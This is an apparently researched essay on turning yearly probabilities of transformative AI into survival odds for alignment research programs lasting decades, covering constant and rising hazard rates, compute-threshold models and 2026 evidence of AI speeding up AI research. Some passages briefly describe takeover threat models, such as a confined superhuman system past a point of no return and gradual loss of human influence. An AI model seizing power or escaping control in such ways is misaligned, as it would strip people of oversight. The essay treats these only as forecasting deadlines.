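# Constant and Rising Yearly Chances of Transformative AI, and the Value of Research That Takes Decades

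## What a yearly chance of AI arrival means for slow research

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as people intend. Much of it concerns models already in use and produces useful results within months. Some of it would take ten or twenty years to produce anything a developer could apply, and it helps only if transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, has not arrived first. Whether to start such slow work depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive in each of the coming years, and on how those yearly chances combine over a decade or two.

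Suppose a group of mathematicians begins work in January 2027 on a theory of how intelligent agents represent goals. They expect to give AI developers a usable theory twenty years later, at the end of 2046. If transformative AI arrives in 2041, the program's fifteenth year, they will have written many papers, but the theory won't be ready to use. If it arrives in 2050, they will have finished three years earlier. Nobody in 2027 knows when it will arrive, so the value of starting depends on the probability that it won't arrive before the end of 2046.

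Real programs come close to this. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, the researcher who writes as TsviBT defends reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of human embryos or reproductive cells, in the hope that it would produce people clever enough to solve alignment. The children would need 15 or 20 years to grow up. TsviBT concedes that the program is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system likely to take over the world shortly after its creation, comes within 15 years. TsviBT's earlier post, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), models the timing of such a plan. In the model, the amplified people cannot solve alignment until at least 20 years after a method of amplifying intelligence exists. They then work through ten stages of inquiry, one after another, averaging two years each, for an average total of 40 years.

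Foundational theory can be slow too. John Wentworth's research agenda, *The Plan*, is to first clear up basic confusions about agency, and then build an AI that learns human values correctly and optimises for them. Wentworth gave the agenda a better than even chance of working in time, and his median guess was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away. New research fields also need years to grow. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, recalls that ten years ago he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Dafoe was then trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

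More money has a limited effect on how long these programs take. *A note about differential technological development* argues that alignment is short of serial labour, meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before. A funder can hire a hundred more people for work that divides into parallel pieces, but on serial work most of them would be waiting for earlier steps to finish.

### Where the deadline falls

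For planning, the useful definition of AI's "arrival" is a deadline. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, sets the threshold at the point where AI brings civilisational change. It gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this point because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it, and events will probably disrupt any plan that takes longer. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that transformative AI is "the deadline for alignment" and gave 2038 as his median date. Once a misaligned system can take over, it is too late to start working out how to align it.

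Ord acknowledges that this deadline is vague. He compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can agree that they were below it in the morning and above it by evening without agreeing on when they entered it. His three examples could also come years apart. A more precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, would be easier to score. But a planner would then also have to forecast the gap between that milestone and the date by which alignment has to work, and would spend a lot of effort on the last awkward 1% of jobs. For deciding what research to start, it therefore seems better to forecast the alignment deadline directly, even though it is vaguely defined.

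The deadline for useful research could fall before AI visibly takes over. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that planners should care about the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. One of his examples is a superhuman system that its developers still keep confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon have their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. The AI might need years to conquer anything, but the outcome would already be settled. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, in which case there is no single day to forecast.

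Other delays have the opposite effect. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and gives a 50% chance that this gap is shorter than ten years. Ord told Wiblin that a superintelligent system just out of a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, and might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level.

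These lags matter more for economic forecasts than for alignment. An AI able to seize power would not need to take over office work first. Inexperience might also keep it from seizing power for a while, but a planner would be unwise to count on that. A yearly chance therefore means little without a specified event. A 5% yearly chance of AGI and a 5% yearly chance of passing the point of no return are different forecasts, and a twenty-year program might finish before one event but after the other.

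### From yearly chances to survival

The mathematics comes from the study of how long things last. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it began mainly as a way for nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers to set profitable rates. Engineers now apply it to parts that fail. Here "failure" is the arrival of transformative AI, and "survival" means only that such AI has not arrived yet, not that people survive.

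The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that AI arrives at time t, given that it has not arrived before. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer, which may read 45 miles per hour now and something different the next instant. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the formula h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the chance that AI has arrived by time t and f(t) is the probability density of its arriving at t, both as seen from the start. The denominator is S(t), and dividing by it restricts attention to the cases in which AI has not yet arrived.

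The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up (integrated) from now to time t. If the hazard rate is the speedometer, H(t) is the distance covered. The link between the two quantities is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

To see why, we can cut the period up to t into very short slices of length d. The chance of getting through one slice without AI is about 1 − h·d, which is almost exactly exp(−h·d) because d is so small. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product of the chances for each slice. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the h·d terms add up to H(t), so the product is exp(−H(t)).

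The last term, the maturity time T, is the number of years until a program yields usable results. For the mathematicians above, T is 20, so the number they need is S(20).

Engineers can estimate the hazard rate of fuel pumps by counting failures among thousands of them, but transformative AI arrives only once, so any figure for h(t) is somebody's judgement. The formulas still apply, because they follow from the rules of probability alone, but their results are only as reliable as the judgement behind h(t).

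The table below gives a five-year example. The yearly chances in the second column are invented for illustration, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Chance of arrival this year, if AI has not come before | Chance of no AI by the year's end, S | Chance of arrival this year, seen from today | Cumulative hazard, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 6% | 90.2% | 5.8% | 0.103 |
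| 3 | 10% | 81.2% | 9.0% | 0.208 |
| 4 | 8% | 74.7% | 6.5% | 0.291 |
| 5 | 5% | 71.0% | 3.7% | 0.343 |

Each figure in the third column is the one above it multiplied by the chance that AI does not arrive that year. For example, 96% times 94% is 90.2%. The chance of arrival within five years is 29%. Adding the yearly chances gives 33%, which is too high because the later chances apply only if AI has not already arrived.

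Reordering the yearly chances in the second column doesn't change S(5), the chance of getting through all five years without AI, which stays at 71%. But it does change the odds for programs that finish sooner. If the five chances ran from smallest to largest, a three-year program would have an 86% chance of finishing before AI arrives, instead of 81%. So two forecasters can agree on the chance that AI arrives within twenty years and still disagree on the chance that a ten-year program finishes first.

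The second and fourth columns are easy to mix up, and the gap between them grows with time. Suppose a forecaster today thinks there is a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives before year 15 begins, and a 4% chance that it arrives during year 15. If year 15 begins without transformative AI, only the other 40% of cases remain, so the chance that it arrives that year is 4 divided by 40, or 10%. The hazard for year 15 is this 10%, and putting the 4% into the survival formula instead would make slow research look safer than the forecaster believes it is.

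*The benefit of intervening sooner* contains an extreme case, which TsviBT calls implausible, where ruin from AGI has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next 100 years and is certain to have happened by the end of them. Today's forecast is the same for every year, but the hazard rate, which is the chance of ruin in a given year if it hasn't happened already, keeps rising. If ruin hadn't happened by the start of year 51, it would have to happen in one of the 50 remaining years, so the chance for that year would be 2%. The chance would be 10% in year 91 and 100% in year 100.

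The other common slip is to treat a yearly probability as though it were a continuous rate. A probability p covers a whole year and cannot exceed 1. A rate applies at each instant and can be any positive number. *Population processes in cyber system variability*, a study that models changes in computer systems, gives the conversion, which for a period of one year is

p = 1 − exp(−rate), or the other way round, rate = −ln(1 − p).

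A 5% yearly chance corresponds to a rate of 0.051, a 10% chance to 0.105 and a 50% chance to 0.693. This is why the last column of the table ends at 0.343 and not at 0.33. For small chances, using the chance itself as the rate makes little difference, and *The benefit of intervening sooner* uses 0.05 as an approximation in its text and the exact rate in its code. For large chances the error matters, since using 0.5 as the rate in the exponential gives a yearly chance of 39% instead of the intended 50%.

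### What a slow program is worth

With these pieces the value of starting a slow program today takes one line:

expected value = V × q × S(T).

V is the value of the results if they are ready in time, q is the chance of technical success, and S(T) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived when the program matures. Suppose, for illustration, that the mathematicians' theory would be worth 100 units, that they have a 30% chance of getting it to work, and that S(20) is 40%. Their program is worth 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 units, compared with 30 if there were no deadline. The survival discount is the fraction lost, 1 − S(T), which is 60% here.

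Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. He therefore values a book at about 80% of what he otherwise would, a smaller reduction than he used to assume.

In the formula, results count only if researchers finish them before AI arrives. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished work matters too, because human researchers could hand an incomplete agenda to early AI researchers and direct them to continue it. People could direct the AI better if they already understood the work well, so partial progress would be valuable even on problems that humans alone would need decades to solve. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, agreed that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but guessed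 that short timelines still make such research about a tenth as useful. He also worried that a mistaken theory might mislead the AI researchers.

Neither of them offers data, but the guess of a factor of ten shows when the objection matters. If unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value, the mathematicians' program rises from 12 units to 13.8, which would change few decisions. If S(20) were only 5%, the program would rise from 1.5 units to 4.35 with the same allowance, almost tripling. The all-or-nothing assumption is therefore a fair approximation for someone who thinks the program has a decent chance of finishing in time, but a poor one for those most likely to dismiss slow research, who think AI will almost certainly arrive first.

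The formula also treats the program's speed as independent of AI progress. TsviBT explicitly makes the same assumption in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, as a simplification that may not be realistic. The assumption fails if AI tools speed up the mathematicians' work, because the theory would then tend to be finished earlier in futures where AI arrives earlier, and a single fixed T could not describe all of these futures.

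## The constant-rate model

The simplest assumption about the hazard rate is that it never changes. If transformative AI hasn't come before 2046, it is then exactly as likely to arrive in that year as it is in 2027. The cumulative hazard over T years is the rate multiplied by T, so the survival formula becomes

S(T) = exp(−rate × T).

Multiplying the yearly chances that AI doesn't arrive gives the same answer. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a twenty-year program has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing first. The table gives the formula's results for three yearly chances of arrival.

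| Yearly chance of AI | S(5) | S(10) | S(20) | Years until AI is as likely as not to have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 34 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 |

Doubling a program's length squares its survival probability, so disagreements about the rate matter much more for slow work. A five-year project is about 1.5 times as likely to finish in time at a yearly rate of 2% as at 10%, while a twenty-year program is about 5.5 times as likely. The mathematicians' theory would be worth 30 units with no deadline, but it is worth 20 at 2% and fewer than 4 at 10%.

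### Memorylessness

Suppose the yearly chance is 5% and the world reaches January 2037 without transformative AI. The chance of getting through the following ten years is 60%, which is what the chance of getting through the previous ten had been in January 2027. In symbols, the chance of surviving another t years after s years have already passed is

S(s + t) / S(s) = exp(−rate × t) = S(t).

The s cancels, so the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait is likely to be. Mathematicians call this property memorylessness, and among continuous distributions only the exponential has it. Under this model, if ten years pass without transformative AI, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start.

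The forecaster's median date moves later as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived. In January 2027 the median is the middle of 2040. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2037, the median will be the middle of 2050. The forecaster is still using the same yearly chance, though critics might accuse them of shifting the goalposts.

The outlook for AI is memoryless, but a research program makes progress. If the mathematicians reach the halfway point, their chance of finishing in time rises from 36% to 60%, because they have only ten years left. A group that starts from scratch in 2037 has the same 36% chance of finishing in time that the mathematicians had in 2027.

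### The hazard rate as a discount rate

Economists worked out how to value uncertain future benefits by studying uncertain lifespans. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) considered how people should spread their spending over a life of unknown length. He weighted the satisfaction from spending at each future date by the chance of being alive to enjoy it.

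Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes the quantity that such a person maximises as the expected value of

∫ exp(−ρt) · u(c(t)) dt,

with the integral running from now until death. Here c(t) is spending at time t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and ρ is an ordinary discount rate, which measures how much less the person cares about a benefit because it comes later. Nobody knows the date of death, so taking the expected value multiplies the satisfaction at each moment by S(t). If the hazard rate is a constant h, the weight on time t is

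exp(−ρt) × exp(−ht) = exp(−(ρ + h)t).

The hazard rate adds to the discount rate. A perfectly patient person with a hazard rate of 0.05 should value future benefits exactly as an immortal with a 5% discount rate would. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later economics paper, models patient people of this kind, with survival probabilities as the only source of discounting.

The constant-rate model treats slow research as losing its value when transformative AI arrives, so the hazard rate of arrival is added to the funder's discount rate. A funder who already discounts at a rate of 0.02 and assumes a constant hazard rate of 0.05 should use 0.07. Results due in twenty years then keep 25% of their value, compared with 37% when only the hazard rate is applied.

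Each extra year of delay therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining expected value. At a 5% yearly chance, a program that slips from five years to six loses 5% of its expected value, and so does one that slips from nineteen to twenty. Comparisons between programs depend only on the gap between their maturity times. A program that takes ten years longer than another has to be 1.67 times as valuable to match it, whether the two take five and fifteen years or ten and twenty. A funder who prefers the slower of two unstarted programs this year will still prefer it next year, unless something besides the date has changed.

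Yaari's weighting works with any survival curve, but it is equivalent to using a single discount rate only if the hazard rate is constant. Human mortality shows how inaccurate a constant rate can be. In Milevsky's example, a 65-year-old has a hazard rate of 0.0081, or about 0.8% a year, which rises exponentially with age. That person has a 5% chance of living another 35 years, but would have a 75% chance if the rate stayed at 0.0081.

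### Extending Ord's estimate for a book

Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which leaves a book about 80% of its value, can be converted into a yearly chance. The five years cover planning the book, winning a contract, writing, waiting for the publisher, and waiting another year or more for the book to influence readers. In his Forethought essay, Ord recalls hesitating over *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought for a time that it was too late to write another.

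If the yearly chance p is constant, then (1 − p)⁵ = 0.8, so p is 4.4%, equivalent to a continuous rate of about 0.045. A ten-year project spans two five-year periods, so it keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its value. A twenty-year project spans four and keeps 41%.

The ten- and twenty-year figures come from a constant-rate calculation that Ord doesn't make. His own forecast has a different shape, with a median of 2038 and a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a century away. A constant rate of 0.045 starting in March 2026 would put the median in 2041 and leave only about a 1% chance beyond a century.

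Even so, by these figures, a five-year project must be worth 1.25 times as much if it succeeds to beat a project that pays off immediately. A ten-year project must be worth 1.56 times as much, and a twenty-year project 2.4 times. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, which would be enough in all three cases. Yet he guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years, it would remain the best only about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. This guess is more pessimistic than the survival figures alone would suggest, partly because he also thinks direct work on AI safety and governance is worth more now, while few people are doing it.

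### Waiting for a breakthrough

A constant rate makes most sense if transformative AI depends on an insight that nobody can predict. If somebody could have the idea in any month, and failed attempts don't bring it closer, the chance is the same every year.

Estimates of how often such insights come are rough. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, estimates that massive, trend-breaking advances come closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years, at least for the automation of software engineering. The post uses this estimate to argue against the AI company Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which it gives a 6% chance. Two advances from the past twenty years or so might qualify: deep learning at substantial scale, which began with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and, less certainly, the scaling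 up of language-model training, which began with GPT-1.

A rate of one breakthrough every ten years would mean a 9.5% chance of at least one in any given year. But that rate is estimated from only two events in twenty years, so it is very uncertain. Even if breakthroughs do come at a fixed rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 80 years to one every three.

Most such breakthroughs might also fall short of transformative AI. In an online discussion after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, one forecaster guessed that each year had about an 8% chance of producing an advance that developers could turn into superhuman coders within one or two years. Examples of such an advance were models that reason in their own internal representations instead of words, and models that keep learning while in use. Another participant doubted that developers could make such changes to a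 model's architecture quickly, and put the chance closer to 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027. Neither had much evidence, and their guesses differ by a factor of more than 25.

If we take the figure of 8% a year at face value and hold it constant, the chance of going twenty years without the breakthrough is 19%. If developers then needed two years to turn the breakthrough into superhuman coders, the chance of going twenty years without superhuman coders would be 22%, because the breakthrough would have to happen in the first eighteen years to produce them in time.

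The breakthrough is also only one way transformative AI could arrive. The forecaster who guessed 8% still thought that scaling up existing methods might be enough. When two routes are independent, their hazard rates add and their survival probabilities multiply. If scaling alone had a 70% chance of not producing transformative AI within twenty years, the chance that neither route produced it would be 70% × 22%, or about 15%. A constant chance of a breakthrough therefore sets a minimum for the total hazard, even if the chance from scaling changes from year to year.

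The argument for a constant rate weakens if AI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Suppose each takes ten years on average. At the start, the chance of AI arriving in the next month is close to zero, because both breakthroughs would have to happen within that month. The chance rises as it becomes more likely that researchers already have the first. A ten-year program has a 74% chance of finishing before AI arrives and a twenty-year program 41%, compared with 37% and 14% if one breakthrough is enough.

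Forecasters also change their estimates because of what they see AI doing, which the constant-rate model doesn't easily explain. Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. If the arrival of transformative AI depended on a single insight that could come at any time, progress on large software tasks would be no reason to expect it sooner.

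### Not knowing which way the chance is moving

The other defence of a constant rate is ignorance. If a forecaster has no idea whether transformative AI is more likely to arrive in 2030 or in 2040, assuming in each case that it hasn't arrived earlier, they have no reason to give the two years different chances.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year since, this person has learned only how many researchers there are, how much computing power is in use and that AGI hasn't arrived. In the simplest version of the model, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and the person's estimate of that chance falls as the failures add up.

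Davidson's central estimate, which combines several versions, was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Spread evenly over the sixteen years from the start of 2021, that is about 0.5% a year. At that rate, a twenty-year program would keep 90% of its value. Ord's figure for the next five years is more than eight times that rate, though his threshold is a little different.

Most of the difference probably comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), lists the constant chance of success and the lack of evidence about how close AI is to the goal among the report's weaknesses. In 2022, leaving out evidence of how close AI was seemed to make the near-term chances too high, because the systems were nowhere near AGI, but by 2026 it makes them look too low. Few people now deciding whether to fund alignment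 research know as little as the person in isolation.

The need for successive breakthroughs is less of a problem for the constant-rate model when the forecaster doesn't know how many remain. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several tasks one after another. In these models, the chance of AGI starts very low and rises over a few decades. After 20 to 50 years of research, though, their probabilities are within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the forecaster has to allow for only a few tasks remaining. This argument doesn't work for someone who is sure that several independent breakthroughs are still missing.

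### The objection from growing inputs

The main objection to a constant rate is that the inputs to AI research have grown. Computing power has increased by many orders of magnitude since 1956, and there are vastly more researchers. It seems absurd to give a handful of people with 1950s computers the same yearly chance of success as today's industry.

Readers of Davidson's report argued about this online using the light bulb. One argued that Thomas Edison searched for a good filament by trying thousands of materials one after another, each no more likely to work than the last. Another replied that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. The chance of success had clearly risen by the nineteenth century. Humphry Davy could make expensive, short-lived electric lights early in the century, and there were dozens of working designs later in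 it.

Both descriptions can be right, because they cover different periods. Edison's search came at the end of a long history, when the other prerequisites were in place, and it was short. A constant rate might likewise describe the next few years of AI well but the decades since 1956 very poorly. For the model to apply to a twenty-year research program, the rate would have to stay constant for longer than Edison's search lasted.

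Davidson has a better reply, which accepts that inputs grow. Suppose every 1% added to the total number of researcher-years so far has the same chance of producing AGI. If the total grows by 11% a year, each year contains between ten and eleven of these 1% steps. Each step takes more work than the last, but the number of steps per year stays the same, so the yearly chance does too. On this view, the yearly chance falls unless research keeps growing exponentially.

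The assumption about percentages has some support in economics. Davidson starts from a common model of technological progress,

dA/dt = δ · r · A^φ,

in which A is the level of AI technology, r is the number of researchers, δ is a positive constant, and φ describes how far existing technology makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, which Davidson says has widespread empirical support, the equation can be solved to give

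A = k · R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ),

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is a constant. When φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, so 1% more research always raises the level of technology by about 2%. The last step is to assume that each 1% rise in technology is equally likely to bring AGI.

That last step is the weakest. Davidson defends it partly by saying that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each further 1% of progress. The obvious alternative is to give every researcher-year the same chance. With exponential growth, this concentrates the probability of AGI in a fairly narrow period, perhaps around 50 years after research begins, with much less at 30 or 70. Davidson rejects such a forecast as too confident for someone who doesn't know how much work AGI will take, even to the nearest factor of ten. This argument works well for a forecaster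 who is that uncertain, but it gives little reason to keep a constant rate if you think current systems show roughly how much work is left.

It also requires steady growth in research inputs. If the number of researchers levelled off, each 1% step would take longer than the one before and the yearly chance would fall. If inputs grew faster than in the past, there would be more steps per year and the chance would rise. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when counting calendar years as trials, 8% when counting percentage increases in research, and 15% when counting percentage increases in the computing power used to build the largest systems. The last two were higher because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow rapidly over the following decade.

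## How more compute and better algorithms change the chance

Davidson's person in isolation knows how fast computing power is growing but not how much of it transformative AI requires. Most forecasters think they have some idea of how much is required, even if only that a thousand times more might be enough and a trillion times more almost certainly would be. A threshold model converts such beliefs into a hazard rate.

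The model tracks effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same results with a tenth of the computation, effective compute grows tenfold with no added chips. Forecasters usually count effective compute in factors of ten, so let L(t) be the base-ten logarithm of the leading developer's effective compute at time t, which rises by 1 with each tenfold increase.

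In this model, transformative AI arrives as soon as L reaches some unknown level. F(L) is the forecaster's probability that the required level is L or lower. The density f(L) is the probability per factor of ten at L, and L'(t) is the rate at which L rises, in factors of ten per year.

During a short time d, L rises by L'(t)·d. At the outset, the forecaster would have given a probability of f(L)·L'(t)·d to the requirement lying in that stretch. Dividing by d, and by 1 − F(L) because AI hasn't arrived yet, gives the hazard rate:

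h(t) = f(L) × L'(t) / (1 − F(L)).

This is like someone walking towards a wall in the dark. Their chance of hitting it in the next second depends on how likely the wall is to be within the next step, given that they haven't hit it yet, and on how fast they are walking. In the formula, the hazard per factor of ten, f(L) / (1 − F(L)), corresponds to the chance that the wall is within the next step, and L'(t) corresponds to the walking speed.

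### Exponential growth and the shape of the belief

When computing power grows exponentially, it gains the same number of factors of ten every year, so L rises at a constant rate, L'(t). The yearly chance of transformative AI, or hazard rate, can then rise, fall or stay level, depending entirely on how much further the forecaster believes L must rise before transformative AI arrives.

Suppose L rises by 0.5 a year, which means that effective compute roughly triples each year. Common estimates in early 2025 were higher. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together would raise L by about 1.1 a year. The table shows the hazard rates calculated from three invented beliefs, all of which give 5% a year today.

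| Belief about the factors of ten still to go | Rate now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, averaging 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Uniform between 0 and 10 | 5% | 6.7% | 10% | 20% |
| Heavy-tailed, with an even chance of more than 10 | 5% | 4% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Under the exponential belief, each further factor of ten has the same chance of being enough, given that the earlier ones weren't. This restates Davidson's assumption about percentage increases, and it produces the constant-rate model.

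With the uniform belief, the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten factors of ten and cannot lie beyond them. At first, a year's progress covers 0.5 of the 10 remaining factors, so the chance of transformative AI that year is 5%. After ten years without transformative AI, only 5 factors remain, and the same progress gives a 10% chance. The chance rises even though progress has not sped up, because the range where the requirement could lie has shrunk. The same happens in TsviBT's case of ruin that was certain within 100 years.

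The heavy-tailed belief in the table gives a probability of 10 / (10 + x) that AI needs more than x further factors of ten. The longer the wait for AI, the more likely it is that the requirement is very far away, so the rate falls. This belief leaves a 9% chance that AI needs more than 100 further factors of ten. Nobody could build a computer that large, so the 9% makes sense only as a rough chance that scaling up existing methods will never be enough.

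Many forecasters probably hold none of these three beliefs. Someone who thinks we can roughly judge from current systems how much work is left has a more bell-shaped belief, with most of the probability around a best guess. If the best guess is five factors of ten away and the standard deviation is 2.5, the hazard rate rises fourteenfold under steady growth, from 1.1% now to 16% in ten years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was the best-known attempt to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require. Cotra based the estimates on biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations, and the highest was all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which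 were for training a neural network comparable to the brain. Cotra then forecast chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when developers could afford each amount. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, so biology narrows the compute requirement less than one might hope. Still, if the probability peaks somewhere in the middle, the hazard rate rises as training runs approach that peak. Training runs have already passed the lowest estimate, the human-lifetime figure. By common estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and it wasn't transformative AI, so any probability assigned to that figure must now shift to larger requirements.

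Forecasters have since become less confident that one number for training compute determines what a model can do. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario AI 2027, now shows its forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It treats the index as linear in L, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. In August 2026 it put the leading models at 161 points and growth at 15 points a year. The threshold model works just as well in these units, as long as f, F and L' all use them.

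### When AI does the research

A forecaster with any of these beliefs should raise the hazard rate if L'(t) rises, and AI itself is the most likely cause of such a rise. Better AI tools write code faster, so researchers can test more ideas and find better algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which produces better tools.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's model of this loop. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Earlier versions of the model used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. But nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough.

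In the August update, the forecasters prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. They start with a simple three-parameter model. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder.

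The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Uplift would be 3x after 5 months, 5x after 10, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. It would reach 20x in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

The length of the wait depends most on how quickly the excess doubles. The wait would be 15 months if the excess doubled every 3.5 months, and 42 months if it doubled every 10 months. Requiring 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of only 1.2x adds about a year.

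Unfortunately, the doubling time is also hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave an uplift of 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for one that the company began using about five months later and released in April 2026. From release to release, that implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 because the later model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo went up to 5, partly out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable. The 1.25x was a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean. A METR study that measured engineers' speed, instead of asking them about it, found uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. (METR is an organisation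 that evaluates AI systems.)

An Automated Coder would raise L'(t), though it would not itself be transformative AI. The increase would be smaller than the coder's uplift might suggest, because writing code is only one part of AI research, and algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. Suppose L rises by 1.1 a year, with 0.6 from more and better chips and 0.5 from algorithms. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, L would rise by 1.6 a year, and the hazard rate would go up by about 45%. The August update also includes a delay that the earlier model lacked, because developers have to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm.

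Even so, the effect on slow research could be large. Under the exponential belief, the yearly rate is a constant 5%. If AI permanently doubles the total growth in effective compute after two years, the rate rises to 10%, and the chance that a ten-year program finishes before transformative AI arrives drops from 61% to 41%.

### Evidence of acceleration so far

The largest acceleration that outsiders have measured is at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks in 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

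If the index tracks L, a forecaster with the exponential belief should raise a 5% hazard rate to 9.5%. But METR got factors from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of analysis, and a factor of 1.4, which would make the rate 7%, when it included models from all developers. The result also concerns well-specified tasks, where AI does best. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. As METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

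METR's figures led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. That put the AI-driven part of the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and they moved their expected dates much earlier.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that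 more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

The evidence from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, in an interview that The News International covered, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A measured trend is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the remark is more recent, and the trend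 might have changed.

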